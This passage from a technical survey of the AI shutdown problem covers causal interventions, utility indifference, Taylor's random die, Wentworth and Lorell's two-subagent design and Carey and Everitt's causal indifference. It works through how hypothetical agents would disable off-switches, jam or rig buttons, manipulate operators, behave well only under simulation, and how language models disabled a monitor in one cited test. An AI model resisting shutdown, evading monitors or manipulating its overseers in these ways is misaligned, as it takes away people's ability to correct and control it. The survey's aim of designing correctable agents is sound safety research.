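To remove the delusion, Ortega and colleagues let the model choose for itself during training while an expert who knows the hidden facts shows what they would have done at each step. Recordings of experts are not enough, because they don't show what would have happened after a different choice. Douglas and colleagues later proved that repeatedly retraining a model on its own actions also removes the delusion, without an expert. The new records include the model's bad guesses and their results, so a choice is no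 longer a sign of hidden knowledge. Douglas and colleagues confirmed this with small models on simple games, and they point out that the methods that turn language models into assistants involve similar retraining.

They found a related error in how models account for their own future actions. In a game of three rounds, a player picks a diamond or a heart each time. Three diamonds always win, a heart in the first round wins half the time, and anything else loses. A model trained on random players' games learns that only a third of the winners started with a diamond, so it usually starts with a heart. It chooses as if a random player would make its later choices, but if it started with a diamond, it would pick two more and win. Retraining the model on its own games reduces this error too.

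Later work treats such delusions as a case of hidden common causes. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) discusses a driving system that learns to brake whenever the dashboard brake light is already on. In the training data, a hazard on the road made the human driver brake, which turned on the light.

### When the executed action is not the chosen one

An agent that treats its action as an intervention normally assumes that whatever it chooses will happen. A supervisor may override the choice, however, or a damaged motor may fail to carry it out. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, showed that common learning algorithms respond to this in different ways. Q-learning, one of the most widely used, estimates the value of taking action a in state s as

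Q(s, a) = reward + γ · E[the highest Q(s′, a′) over all next actions a′]

where s′ is the next state and γ discounts later rewards. By taking the highest value, the algorithm assumes that the agent's best next action will also be the one executed. Langlois and Everitt prove that, if it tries every action in every state often enough, it learns the policy that would be best if nobody ever changed its actions.

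Suppose an agent gets a reward of 10 for going straight to a goal and 9 for disabling its off-switch first, but a supervisor stops half of the direct attempts. Q-learning compares 10 with 9 and leaves the switch alone, whereas an algorithm that keeps whichever policy gets the most reward on average compares 5 with 9 and disables it.

Langlois and Everitt tested four algorithms in two small grid worlds, one with an off-switch and one with a bottle of whisky. Drinking the whisky gives a small reward but makes many of the agent's later actions random.

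| Algorithm | What it assumes about its next action | Disables the off-switch | Drinks the whisky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | The best action is executed | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | The action its policy picks is executed | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Uses the action actually executed | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | Nothing; compares total rewards | Yes | No |

None of the algorithms gets both worlds right, because in both worlds something replaces the agent's chosen actions, and each algorithm either allows for this or doesn't. Designers can get the right behaviour from Q-learning, but they have to decide that drunkenness is part of how the world responds to the agent's choices and that the supervisor's override is a change to the action.

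In a third experiment, a supervisor simulated the agent before letting it do a real task, and aborted the task if the simulated agent exploited a flaw in the reward. Q-learning exploited the flaw in both settings and was caught every time. Evolution strategies learned to behave well in the simulation and exploit the flaw in the real task. Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning may be preferable here, although it earns less, because its behaviour makes the flaw obvious to the supervisor.

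Some current language-model agents also have their actions changed by another model. In *Agent-Editing World Model* (2026), a second model judges each step an agent proposes and rewrites unhelpful steps before they are carried out. The agent's history then contains the rewritten reasoning and action instead of the agent's own. Ortega and colleagues' argument implies that an agent that conditions on this history could treat a rewritten step as evidence of something it never observed.

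### An action that depends on its goal

Compagno and Zennaro (2026), in *Teleological Inference in Structural Causal Models via Intentional Interventions*, propose an operation that keeps the agent out of the causal model but gives a reason for its action. They start with a model in which warm weather or a heater can warm a room, and the weather has no effect on the heater. If the heater is on mainly in cold weather, the model cannot explain this, but the presence of a person who dislikes the cold could. Adding the person's intention as a variable would create a loop, because the temperature would affect the heater, which affects the temperature.

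They use two copies of the model instead, with the same background conditions. Nobody intervenes in the first copy. In the second, the heater's setting depends on the temperature in the first:

do⋆(heater⋆ = f(temperature))

The person responds to how warm the room would have been without them. The ordinary intervention do(X = x) is a special case in which the agent pays attention to nothing and f always gives x.

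In a simulation with 10,000 data points, the weather is warm half the time, and without the person the heater is on half the time, whatever the weather. The person turns the heater on if the room would otherwise be cold and off if it would be warm. The heater is then never on in warm weather and on about half the time in cold weather, so a statistical test detects the person's influence. The rule is strange because when the heater would have come on by itself in cold weather, the person predicts a warm room, turns the heater off and ends up cold. But Compagno and Zennaro don't require agents to be rational.

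The same method can identify a goal. Smoking causes both pleasure and lung damage, and an experimenter can find out which of them people smoke for by changing each one separately. If people smoke less when smoking stops being pleasant, but just as much when it stops being harmful, they smoke for pleasure.

The method assumes that the agent knows the causal structure and that conditions stay much the same between its prediction and its action. It also cannot detect an agent who sets a variable to the value it would have had anyway. The investigator must also be confident of the causal graph, because a heater that automatically follows the weather forecast would produce a similar pattern even in an empty room.

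Compagno and Zennaro don't discuss stop buttons, but their operation describes an ordinary press better than do(pressed) does. A person predicts what the agent will do if it keeps running, and presses the button if the prediction is bad. In this more accurate model, the press depends on the prediction. An agent that planned with the model and preferred to keep running would again have a reason to make the prediction look good, which is the incentive that do(pressed) was meant to remove.

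## Tying the intervention to a rare physical event

A designer who wants do(pressed) to refer to something in the world can build a hidden device that very occasionally, at random, forces the button down or holds it up. When this happens, the device sets the button regardless of anyone's reasons, as an intervention does in the model, and the agent's objective can refer to these events. Stuart Armstrong proposed an early version of this idea in 2010. The AI researcher Jessica Taylor later applied it to the stop button and found two problems.

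### An agent that is indifferent to its detonator

Armstrong's paper *Utility indifference* (2010) describes a hypothetical AI whose goals nobody fully understands. The AI has explosives attached, and a person is ready to set them off at the first sign of betrayal. This threat alone gives the AI a reason to take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. If the AI were indifferent to the explosion, taking control would only complicate its plans, so it would probably misbehave without disarming anything first.

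The indifference concerns a random event X, such as a quantum measurement. Suppose the measurement is part of the detonator circuit. It lets the current through with a probability of 99.9% (X = 1) and otherwise blocks it (X = 0). Armstrong groups together all possible worlds that have the same history up to the measurement. Within each group, the worlds with X = 0 keep their original utility u, and the worlds with X = 1 get

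v = u − (average utility if X = 1) + (average utility if X = 0)

If the AI expects 0 after an explosion and 10 if the current fails, this adds 10 to every world where the current flows, so the AI expects 10 either way. Armstrong proves that its decisions before the measurement don't depend on the probability of X = 1.

The correction that Soares and colleagues examined has the same form, but it compares a pressed button with an unpressed one. An agent can exploit that comparison by building an arm that presses the button when a coin lands tails, but it cannot make the result of a quantum measurement depend on a coin. Armstrong also prefers a quantum measurement because its probability stays constant and the AI can't work out the result in advance. If the AI were certain that the current would flow, all worlds with X = 0 would be impossible, and calculating their average utility would mean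 dividing zero by zero.

The AI is indifferent to the measurement, but it still has a reason to stop a person from pressing the detonator. A person who presses it and gets no explosion may attack the AI in some other way, so the AI expects a utility of only 6 if the current fails. The corrected utility after a press is then 6 whether or not the current flows, compared with 10 if nobody presses.

### Acting on a belief that the agent doesn't hold

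In *False thermodynamic miracles*, Armstrong asks how an AI that knows an event to be almost impossible could behave as if it were almost certain. The example is a signal that travels along a wire through a noisy gas. Very rarely, the random motion of the molecules will erase the signal and write a different one in its place. Armstrong calls this a thermodynamic miracle, although, unlike Lewis's miracles, it breaks no law of nature. The AI's utility is a constant C in every world where no miracle happens, so its expected utility is

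P(no miracle) · C + P(miracle) · E[u | miracle]

If the AI cannot make a miracle more likely, its actions affect only the last factor. It therefore plans as if a miracle will happen, while correctly believing that it won't. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) prove in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* that such an agent behaves exactly like one that is certain of the miracle.

Suppose the wire leads to a second AI, which switches on if it receives a particular 100-digit binary code and erases itself otherwise. People send the code. The first AI expects it to arrive, but plans only for worlds in which noise has replaced it with 100 random binary digits. These match the code with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰, so the first AI acts as if the second will never switch on. Once the code arrives, the first AI's actions affect its utility only in worlds where the noise happened to produce the same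 code. It then acts as if the second AI is on and abandons its earlier plans. It knew this would almost certainly happen, but in nearly all the worlds where it does, the first AI's actions don't affect its utility.

The event has to be random because an event with ordinary causes would also give the agent evidence about the past. Armstrong illustrates this in *JFK was not assassinated* with an agent that can never believe Kennedy was assassinated. At first it suspects that the films are fakes and the witnesses are deluded. After years of failing to expose a conspiracy, it expects all new evidence to look as it would if Kennedy had been shot. By then its predictions are normal, but the false belief has changed its view of the past.

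The designers of an indifferent agent want a different future with the same past. A random event allows this because nothing earlier explains its outcome. In a causal model, conditioning on a variable that has no causes gives the same result as intervening on it, so designers can get the effect of do(pressed) from an ordinary conditional probability. This fails if the agent finds a pattern in the noise that the designers missed.

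One commenter on *False thermodynamic miracles* worried that the AI may behave erratically once it has strong evidence that there was no miracle. The few remaining hypotheses that include a miracle may be strange, such as a demon that fakes the evidence. Armstrong thought the problem was real but solvable. In the example, noise has about a one in 10³⁰ chance of writing exactly the right code, so even a very implausible story about a trick could become more probable. A shorter signal would reduce the problem, and another commenter suggested a design that needs only one bit.

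### A die that blocks or forces the button

Taylor's version uses a three-sided die, X, and a button that can go down only at one fixed time. With a tiny probability ε the die shows a, and a hidden mechanism holds the button up. With the same probability it shows b, and the mechanism pushes the button down. Otherwise it shows ∅ and the button works normally. The agent can see the button but not the die. Its utility function is

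U = q · [X = a] · U_N + (1 − q) · [X = b] · U_S

where U_N rewards normal work and U_S rewards shutting down, as before. A bracket equals 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 if not, and q is a weight between 0 and 1. If the die shows ∅, the agent's utility is 0 whatever it does. Its expected utility is therefore

E[U] = ε · (q · E[U_N | X = a] + (1 − q) · E[U_S | X = b])

The die has no causes and affects only the button, so the two expectations equal E[U_N | do(not pressed)] and E[U_S | do(pressed)]. The mechanism overcomes any force on the button, so pushing or jamming it changes neither term except through lost work. Let q be 1/2, and suppose normal work is worth 10, jamming the button loses 0.5 of that, and shutting down is worth c. Without the factor ε, the agent gets 5 + c/2 if it leaves the button alone and 4.75 + c/2 if it jams it, so it leaves the button alone for every value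 of c. When the objective switched from U_N to U_S after a press, the agent left the button alone only for a limited range of c.

The agent also does what the button indicates. If the button goes down, the die cannot have shown a, so only U_S matters. The agent knows that a person almost certainly pressed the button, but its utility is 0 in the worlds where that happened. Before the button's fixed time, it works towards an average of the two functions. Taylor expects it to gather resources then and put off important decisions until it has seen the button.

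In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) analyse this kind of objective under the name "causal indifference". They leave out the die and apply do() directly to the human's request. Unlike Armstrong's correction, this objective gives the agent a reason to prepare for a shutdown. Suppose the agent can make heavy machinery respond to shutdown commands, which lowers utility by 0.1 in normal work and raises it by 5 in a shutdown. With q = 1/2, this is clearly worth doing. With q = 0.99, the agent would lose 0.099 and gain only 0.05, so it would leave the machinery as it is.

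Carey and Everitt prove that, under some assumptions, a causally indifferent agent shuts down on request and does the user no harm on average. One assumption is that people will still ask for a shutdown whenever they would be better off with one. The objective does not reward the agent for keeping them informed enough to do so.

### Bets that the agent should refuse

The die makes a press independent of what the human wants, and the agent bets accordingly. Suppose a claim pays 1 if the human did not want a stop, and the bet counts only if the button goes down. In the earlier example, the human wants no stop with probability 0.9 under do(pressed), so the agent will pay up to 0.90 for the claim. After a real press, that probability is 0.009 / 0.099, so the claim is worth about 0.09. Someone who sells it for 0.90 makes about 0.81 on average each time the button goes down.

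This works only if U_S depends on the money, because U_S determines what the agent wants after a press. A bet that counts only if the button stays up doesn't have this requirement. The agent will pay up to 0.10 for a claim that the human wanted a stop, although the real probability is 0.01 / 0.901, or about 0.011.

The agent has the probabilities right and could correctly predict that the seller will profit. But its utility is 0 in nearly all the worlds where that happens, so the loss matters only to the people whose money it is spending.

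A commenter on *False thermodynamic miracles* describes a more extreme gamble, in which a device makes the AI slightly better off if a miracle occurs and destroys the Earth if it doesn't. Someone who merely thought a miracle was very likely might hesitate to use the device, but Armstrong's agent would switch it on because its utility is constant in every world where the Earth is destroyed this way.

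### When people press and nothing happens

Eliezer Yudkowsky pointed out to Taylor that the agent also plans for how people react to a broken button. If the die shows a, someone may push the button, see nothing happen and try to stop the agent by other means, such as bombs. The agent has reason to plan for this interference because its normal work counts in exactly the worlds where the die shows a.

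In the earlier example, someone tries to press the button with probability 0.099. If they always destroy the agent by other means when the press fails, its normal work is worth 0.901 × 10 = 9.01. If the agent can give up 0.5 to manipulate people into leaving it alone after a failed press, it gets 9.5. In the original problem, the agent jammed the button because it faced the same two values. The incentive to manipulate people is weaker if they are less likely to succeed. If the other means work one time in ten, normal work is worth about 9.90, and the agent will give up at most 0.1 for manipulation.

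The agent can't see the die, so it has to manipulate people before it knows whether the button will fail. It therefore manipulates the real operators, whose button almost certainly works, to prevent a reaction they will almost certainly never have. Designers could tell people not to use bombs if the button fails, but Taylor considers this brittle and unrealistic.

Taylor attributes both problems to the agent ignoring nearly all of the actual probability, which makes it act on strange beliefs about how the button relates to people's intentions. A larger ε wouldn't change the agent's choices, since it would only multiply expected utility by a constant. It would also make the button fail more often; at ε = 0.25, a quarter of genuine presses would do nothing. Taylor thinks a better design would avoid causal counterfactuals altogether, including those simulated by a rare event, but is unsure whether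 such a design exists.

The resistance problem could also affect Hudson's agent, which chooses actions by how well they would serve its original goal if it refused all updates. The agent can refuse, and in the training Hudson describes it sometimes does, so it can learn what follows from a refusal. In a test with three language models, a prompt that gave them this kind of goal reduced the rate at which they disabled a monitor from 73% to 1%. However, Hudson's theory assumes that refusing has no negative consequences. If people respond to a refusal by cutting the power, the agent will predict the power cut and again prefer actions that prevent it. The test didn't examine how people respond to refusals.

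### A random check instead of a forced press

A rare event does not have to override the variable's usual causes. Armstrong and O'Rourke describe a robot that gives wristbands to adults at a concert and later serves drinks. It gains a point for each drink it gives to someone with a wristband and loses a point for each drink it gives to someone without one. It also loses a point if it asks for ID or if a human finds its mistake. The human checks a random 1% of people and corrects any wrong wristbands.

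Half of the people are adults, and two-thirds look old enough. If the robot gives wristbands only to those who look old enough, it can expect about 0.50 points per person. If it gives one to everybody, it can expect 0.99, so it does that.

Armstrong and O'Rourke solve this by counting drinks only when the human has checked the person's ID. The robot then gains a point for a drink if the person is an adult and loses one if not. It can't influence who is randomly selected for a check or how old anyone is, and it now gives wristbands and drinks only to people it believes are adults.

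Planning only for the rare event does less harm here than in Taylor's design. The people whose ID the human checks are a fair sample of the crowd, so the robot's view of who is an adult stays accurate. Taylor's die, by contrast, makes the button independent of what the human wants. A stop button would need a rare event that revealed the human's real wishes without letting the agent influence them, which is much harder to arrange than an ID check.

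### Correcting the weights of the agent's goals

Armstrong came to accept that a press by a human and a press by a quantum event "are not really the same", and in *The best value indifference method (so far)* he proposed a fix that doesn't need the rare event. The agent uses accurate probabilities for everything, including the button, and a correction changes how much weight it gives each goal after it sees the button.

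Armstrong gives a small example in *Translation "counterfactual"*. The probability of a press is 1/2 until the agent does something that raises it to 3/4. If a press means that the agent should shut down, the probabilities are as follows.

| | Before the action | After it, uncorrected | After it, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Button pressed, agent pursues shutdown | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Button pressed, agent pursues normal work | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |
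| Button not pressed, agent pursues normal work | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

With the correction, the agent still expects a press with the true probability of 3/4, so it bets sensibly. But each goal still applies half the time, so the balance between them hasn't changed.

In general, let w be the weight that the shutdown goal would have without any correction, and w′ the corrected weight. After each action, the agent adds to the new w

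(current w′) − (expected value of the new w, given the action)

In the example this is 1/2 − 3/4 = −1/4. After a press the weight falls from 1 to 3/4, but without one it falls from 0 to −1/4, which cannot be a probability. Armstrong's rule then takes the nearest weights that lie between 0 and 1 and still average 1/2, which are 2/3 after a press and 0 otherwise, as in the table. Armstrong also considers allowing negative weights, but the agent would then have some reason to act against the shutdown goal whenever the button wasn't pressed.

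The correction prevents the agent from exploiting a lottery. For example, two goals might each have a weight of 1/2, and the agent might arrange for the first to apply only if it wins a lottery at odds of one in a million. An agent that pretended the weights hadn't changed would act as if it had an even chance of winning. With the correction, the agent almost certainly loses and then pursues a nearly equal mixture of both goals. The correction cancels only the change that the agent expects from its own action, so the agent can still learn from people, and an unexpected sign that they want a shutdown can change the weights a great deal.

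The repair has a serious drawback for a stop button. In the example, the agent gives shutdown a weight of only 2/3 after a press, because the agent itself made the press more likely. Armstrong acknowledges that such corrections can accumulate until the agent no longer follows the goal that people chose. He replies that an agent usually gets more reward when people agree with its goal, which gives it a reason to avoid this drift. But an operator needs every press to work, and this incentive does not guarantee that.

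A commenter on Armstrong's post could not write down even a simple shutdown problem in this framework, because it was unclear what w should be before anyone had touched the button. Armstrong suggested using the probability of a shutdown command if the agent followed a fixed default policy. Designers would have to choose that policy, and the agent would have to work out what people would have done if it had behaved differently. Armstrong was unsure what would happen after several actions with large effects.

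The correction also misses interference that leaves the probability of a press unchanged. Suppose a press has probability 1/2 in the earlier coin example, and the agent keeps people away from the button and builds the arm. The probability of a press is still 1/2, so there is no correction. But normal work now goes ahead only on heads, when it is worth 10, so its contribution to expected utility rises from 2.5 to 5.

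In the comments, Armstrong agreed that the agent has no such influence over a quantum event. The proposed extension makes the agent's goal depend on whether people would have pressed the button under the default policy. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that this doesn't help if people want the button to give them actual control, since the agent would respond to a hypothetical press instead of a real one.

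### Which event the objective now refers to

Taylor's die specifies how the button goes down. The cause is something like the hidden spring, which the two-variable model could not distinguish from other causes. The die also comes close to meeting Woodward's conditions, provided people notice only the button and not the mechanism.

Armstrong's later post *Which counterfactuals should an AI follow?* shows what can happen without a specified cause. A judge tells a juror to act as if the accused had not been in a brawl, just after a journalist has mentioned it in court. If the juror sets "brawl" to false and keeps everything else they heard, the best explanation may be that the journalist and the judge are conspiring to frame the accused. That would suggest he is innocent, which is not what the judge meant. An agent that sees someone push the button but plans as if it will stay up also needs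 an explanation, and the die provides one.

The designers still have to specify which physical event counts as the die showing a. Armstrong has the same problem with miracles, because he must define where they occur and exclude any that the AI causes. One commenter pointed out that an AI that cares only about worlds in which its explosives don't go off would try to stop people from pressing the detonator. Armstrong replied that it should care about worlds in which a certain wire fails to carry the signal. But an AI could cause that failure by cutting the wire, unless the definition also requires the failure to happen by chance.

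The agent has a very strong incentive to exploit any gap in the definition. If ε is one in a million, q is 1/2, normal work is worth 10 and shutting down is worth 0, the agent's expected utility is 0.000005. If it could guarantee that the die shows *a*, its expected utility would be 5. A plan with only a 1 in 100,000 chance of rigging the die is therefore worth about ten times as much as leaving the die alone. Even if nobody can influence a quantum measurement, an agent could tamper with the equipment that performs it. If the utility function refers to a record of the result, forging the record is enough. The distinction between the event, the sensor reading and the variable thus matters as much for the die as for the button.

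A die that nobody could rig would give do(pressed) a definite physical meaning, but not the one the designers need. The objective would be about a mechanism pushing the button down, whereas the designers care about a person pressing it for a reason. Both of Taylor's problems come from this difference, so describing the die more precisely would not solve them.

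## Two subagents that each take the state of the button as given

Taylor's objective is the sum of two expected utilities, one for worlds where a mechanism holds the button up and one for worlds where it pushes the button down. In *A shutdown problem proposal* (January 2024), the AI safety researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell assign each expected utility to a separate subagent and remove the mechanism.

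The agent acts, someone presses the button or leaves it alone, and the agent sees which and acts again. It contains two subagents:

- the work subagent maximises E[U_N | do(not pressed), observations]
- the shutdown subagent maximises E[U_S | do(pressed), observations]

As before, U_N rewards normal work and U_S rewards shutting down. The subagents have to agree on every action, and if either vetoes one, the agent takes a default action its designers chose in advance. Each subagent plans as if the button will end up in its favoured state in a way that is "not causally downstream of anything in the universe".

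Wentworth and Lorell want an agent that responds to the button, doesn't manipulate it, and builds only child agents that behave the same way. Soares and colleagues had not achieved all three at once. The proposal assumes that both subagents reason well, that they can negotiate and make binding contracts, and that the default action is not the best option for either.

### A bet on the button

Wentworth and Lorell first claim that the subagents will bet all their influence on the button. Suppose that these are the options for the second step:

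| Option | U_N | U_S |
|---|---|---|
| Normal work | 10 | 0 |
| Shutdown | 0 | 10 |
| Reduced work | 6 | 6 |
| Default action | 2 | 2 |

If the subagents had to settle on one option in advance, they might agree on reduced work, which gives each of them 6. But they can instead sign a contract under which the shutdown subagent takes control if the button goes down and the work subagent takes control if it stays up. Each is certain that the button will be in the position that gives it control, so each expects 10 and is willing to give up all control in the other case.

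Under the contract, the agent works normally if nobody presses the button and shuts down if someone does, as the designers wanted. If a press has probability 0.099, as in the earlier example, the work subagent wins about nine times in ten.

The contract has to be binding because the subagent that loses will not conclude that it has lost. After a real press, the work subagent receives a signal that the button is down. Its model fixes the button as up, so it concludes that the signal is a false alarm. Shutting down gives it 0 and a veto would give it the default value of 2, so it would veto the shutdown if it still could. If its model doesn't allow for false alarms, the signal has probability zero and the subagent's expected utility given the signal is undefined.

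One commenter found it odd that the subagents have to keep operating in a world that contradicts their beliefs. The reply was that all causal decision theory agents are odd in this way, since they act as if they believed a model that the do() operation has changed. The changed variable here is the state of the button, which the agent can observe, whereas for Suzie it was her own choice.

### Keeping both options open

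The second claim concerns the first step, before anyone knows the state of the button. The agent's action in that step must be at least as good as the default action for both subagents. The work subagent might want to build a child agent that only maximises U_N, but this would probably be worse than the default for the shutdown subagent, which would veto it.

This protection can be stronger than the one in Taylor's design. In the earlier example, an agent that gave normal work a weight of 0.99 didn't make heavy machinery respond to shutdown commands. Suppose that the default action is to install no machinery, and that the shutdown subagent values this at 0, unresponsive machinery at −5, and responsive machinery at 0. The shutdown subagent then vetoes unresponsive machinery, however much the work subagent would gain from it, but has no reason to veto responsive machinery.

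The veto guarantees only the outcome of the default action. If unresponsive machinery is already running, doing nothing leaves it running, so the shutdown subagent has to bargain for any improvement.

### Why neither subagent tries to move the button

Thornley has proposed training agents to have no preference between shutting down and carrying on. *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* describes how an agent with such gaps in its preferences might still gain by manipulating the button. Suppose a fair coin determines how well things go, and the button goes down half the time whichever way the coin lands. Normal work is worth 10 on heads and 2 on tails, and shutting down is worth 4 on heads and 8 on tails. If the agent makes the button go down on tails and stay up on heads, a press is as likely as before, but the average value of normal work when the button is up rises from 6 to 10, and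 the average value of shutting down when it is down rises from 6 to 8.

An agent that merely refuses to trade one kind of outcome for the other has no objection to this, because it only replaces worse outcomes with better ones of the same kind. Two subagents that condition on the state of the button would also agree to it. If the subagents instead use do(not pressed) and do(pressed), the coin still lands heads half the time and both values stay at 6, so they gain nothing.

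A commenter on the proposal thought that the subagents would manipulate the button anyway. Suppose that somebody has entered the AI in a lottery for paperclips, which the work subagent values, and that winning would also make the AI harder to shut down. The commenter reduced this to three equally likely scenarios:

| Scenario | U_N | U_S |
|---|---|---|
| The button is pressed | 0 | 0 |
| The button is not pressed | 0 | 0 |
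| The AI controls the button | 6 | −6 |

The subagents only have to decide whether the AI should press the button in the third scenario. If it doesn't, the button is unpressed in the second and third scenarios, and the work subagent expects (0 + 6) / 2 = 3. The button is pressed only in the first scenario, so the shutdown subagent expects 0. If the AI does press the button in the third scenario, the work subagent expects 0 and the shutdown subagent expects (0 − 6) / 2 = −3. Both subagents therefore prefer a plan in which the AI doesn't press the button.

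| | Plan not to press | Plan to press |
|---|---|---|
| Work subagent, conditioning on "not pressed" | 3 | 0 |
| Shutdown subagent, conditioning on "pressed" | 0 | −3 |
| Work subagent, do(not pressed) | 2 | 2 |
| Shutdown subagent, do(pressed) | −2 | −2 |

The reply was that the subagents intervene on the button instead of conditioning on its state. An intervention sets the button in all three scenarios without changing their probabilities. The work subagent therefore expects (0 + 0 + 6) / 3 = 2 and the shutdown subagent expects −2 under every plan. The commenter agreed that the calculation had used conditioning but raised other objections.

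Wentworth and Lorell are less confident about this third claim than about the other two. They worry that bets with outside agents, whose models treat the button normally, could give the AI a reason to move it. A bribe would be even simpler. Neither subagent has a reason of its own to interfere with the button, but if someone offers the AI a small payment to jam it, both accept, because each believes that jamming makes no difference to whether the button is pressed.

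The design probably also inherits the weaknesses of causal decision theory in cases like Newcomb's problem, as one reply acknowledges. For example, operators might first simulate the agent and its button, and give the real agent fewer resources if they have to stop the simulated one. Intervening on the real button doesn't change the simulated button, so the agent could still gain by keeping people from pressing the simulated button. The suggested remedy is to intervene on every simulated button as well, as functional decision theory would, but the agent would then have to recognise all of them.

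### Vetoes and bargaining

The obvious default action is to do nothing, but a subagent that wants to shut down may consider inaction ideal. It would then veto every other action, and the agent would never do any work. Wentworth and Lorell therefore need a U_S that gives some available plan a higher value than doing nothing, which is awkward because U_S is supposed to reward inactivity.

They would also like the work subagent to have most of the bargaining power, so that the agent spends its time on useful work while keeping the option of shutting down. A commenter doubted that designers can arrange this when both subagents have a full veto, because either could threaten to block everything unless it gets an equal share. The commenter suggested three remedies and saw problems with each:

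- Designers could give the subagents different amounts of computing power, but this would make the outcome harder to predict.
- Some vetoes could fail at random, but that would weaken the protection the vetoes provide, and threats might still pay.
- Designers could choose what each subagent expects the other to do, so that threats look too risky. But those fixed expectations might mislead the agent when it deals with other systems that resemble its subagents.

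Suppose the subagents agree on a plan, and no alternative would make one of them better off without making the other worse off. If they can also randomise between plans, a standard result in bargaining theory implies that the plan they choose maximises a weighted average of their two expected utilities, as in Taylor's objective. Taylor's designers choose the weight on normal work, w, whereas here the negotiation determines it, and it can change from one decision to the next. As one of the replies points out, the combined agent's "probability" that the button stays up would mostly reflect how strong each subagent's bargaining position is. An observer might therefore misread a w of 0.9 as meaning that the agent expects a press one time in ten.

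Another objection is that the shutdown subagent will veto investments. Suppose the default action gives the agent 0 at every step, while investing gives −1 at the first step and 10 at every later one. Designers would normally want the agent to invest. But the shutdown subagent is certain that the agent will shut down at the second step, so it compares −1 with 0 and vetoes the investment.

The reply was that these numbers measure U_N, while the shutdown subagent's utility function is U_S, which might not count the loss at all. That answers the example as stated, but the problem could remain if U_S rewards stopping with little further impact, because a half-built power station may be worse than an empty field. The agent could then invest only in projects that it can abandon with little impact, unless the work subagent offered something in return.

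Each subagent also has to prefer negotiating to getting rid of the other. One commenter expected them to try to murder each other before anyone touched the button, because killing the other would remove its veto, and added that the balance might fail if one became much more intelligent. This is a version of the original shutdown problem inside the agent, with a veto in place of the button. Wentworth and Lorell list it among the problems they have assumed away.

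### More than one chance to press

The two-subagent design allows for a single button press, between the first step and the second. A commenter pointed out that in an agent that runs for longer, the subagents might agree to build a child agent that checks the button only once, in the first round. If the button is down, the child pursues U_S forever, and if it is up, U_N forever. Each subagent is certain of the result of that check, so each expects the child to pursue its own goal forever. People are unlikely to press the button so early, so the child would probably spend the rest of its existence on normal work and would have the usual reasons to disable the button.

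Wentworth and Lorell's version for longer periods avoids this by adding subagents. One assumes that nobody ever presses the button and maximises U_N. For every time T there is another that maximises

E[U_S | do(not pressed before T, pressed at T)]

The subagent for the tenth round believes that the button will be up in the first round and down in the tenth. A child that ignores later presses would keep working after the tenth round, which is probably worse for this subagent than the default action, so it vetoes the child. This veto protects against ignored presses only at times that have their own subagent. Adding these subagents also makes the investment problem harder, because a plan must now be acceptable to a subagent for every possible shutdown time.

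They suggest extending the approach to any channel through which people instruct an agent, with one subagent for each possible sequence of instructions. The number of subagents that can veto a plan then grows very quickly. A button that people could first press in any of ten rounds needs 11 subagents, but ten yes-or-no instructions need 1,024. If each subagent independently had a 1% chance of vetoing a given plan, all 11 would accept it about 90% of the time, but all 1,024 would accept it only about once in 30,000 attempts. A commenter raised this problem while accepting that the method might work for shutdown alone. Another replied that subagents for neighbouring times would have nearly the same preferences, so their vetoes would not be independent. That helps with the timing of a press, but two different instructions may have very little in common.

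### A button that nobody can reach

Both subagents have bet everything on the state of the button, so both want it read accurately. Suppose the contract is worth 10 to whichever subagent wins, and the reading is wrong 1% of the time. Each subagent is certain of the button's state and doubts only the reading, so each expects 9.9. If a locked vault with its own cameras would reduce the error rate to 0.1%, each would expect 9.99 and accept a loss of up to 0.09 to have the vault built.

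The commenter who had proposed the three scenarios pointed out that such a vault would have no people in it. The subagents don't mind if humans press the button, since they think pressing it doesn't affect its state, but they do mind if humans cut the wire or stand in front of the camera. In the vault, the probability of a press falls from 0.099 to about zero, but neither subagent's model includes this change.

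Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that the agent has no reason to keep the button working for people, or to keep the people alive. The agent would not especially care if one of its plans killed the operators as a side effect.

According to a reply in the discussion of the proposal, the shutdown subagent would not veto removing the button. Its job is to block child agents that only maximise U_N, and the button is safe only because the work subagent has no reason to remove it. This seems right if "removal" means taking the button away from people. But if removing it also stopped the signal that settles the contract, the shutdown subagent would expect to lose its bet and would use its veto.

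The veto solves an earlier problem, in which an agent that planned only under do(button = not pressed) cut the wire to prevent false alarms. In the two-subagent design, the shutdown subagent expects the signal to arrive with probability 0.99, so an intact wire is worth 9.9 to it and a cut wire is worth 0, and it vetoes the cut. The work subagent would likewise veto a device that always sends "pressed", so the two will agree only to changes that make the signal more reliable.

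This depends on both interventions applying to the button. One commenter asked what would happen if the designers applied them to the signal instead. Each subagent would then be certain what the signal will be and see no use for the equipment that carries it. When the agent copied itself, it could save money by leaving the receiver out of the copies, and a real press would have no effect on them. The reply, that both subagents want an accurate reading, is correct for interventions on the button but doesn't address this case. The contract also depends on both subagents meaning the same thing by "pressed".

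### Keeping people informed

Even if people can reach the button, they may not know when to press it. Carey and Everitt study this problem for causal indifference, whose objective is the sum of the two subagents' expected utilities with equal weights. They require three things of an agent that people can safely shut down:

1. It is obedient, which means that it shuts down whenever the human asks, including in situations where the human would not normally ask.
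2. It ensures that the human is vigilant. A vigilant human asks for a shutdown whenever, given what they know, they can expect to be better off with one.
3. It is cautious, which means that shutting it down never leaves the human with a negative expected utility. This prevents an agent from making itself indispensable.

An agent that meets all three conditions gives the human an expected utility of at least zero. A causally indifferent agent meets the first if obedience is possible and the penalty for ignoring a request is large enough. The proof assumes the other two.

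Their counterexample, given here with simpler numbers, shows why it has to. Half of a chatbot's users want it to stop. All of those users ask it to stop if it doesn't manipulate them, but only half ask if it does. The chatbot gets 1 for continuing when nobody has asked it to stop and loses 1 for continuing when somebody has. Manipulation adds another 0.1 when the chatbot continues, perhaps because flattery makes conversations longer.

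A causally indifferent chatbot considers a world in which no request arrives and a world in which one does. Without manipulation, it expects a value of 1 in the first world and, if it obeys, 0 in the second. Manipulation raises the first value to 1.1 and leaves the second at 0, so the chatbot manipulates its users and obeys every request it receives.

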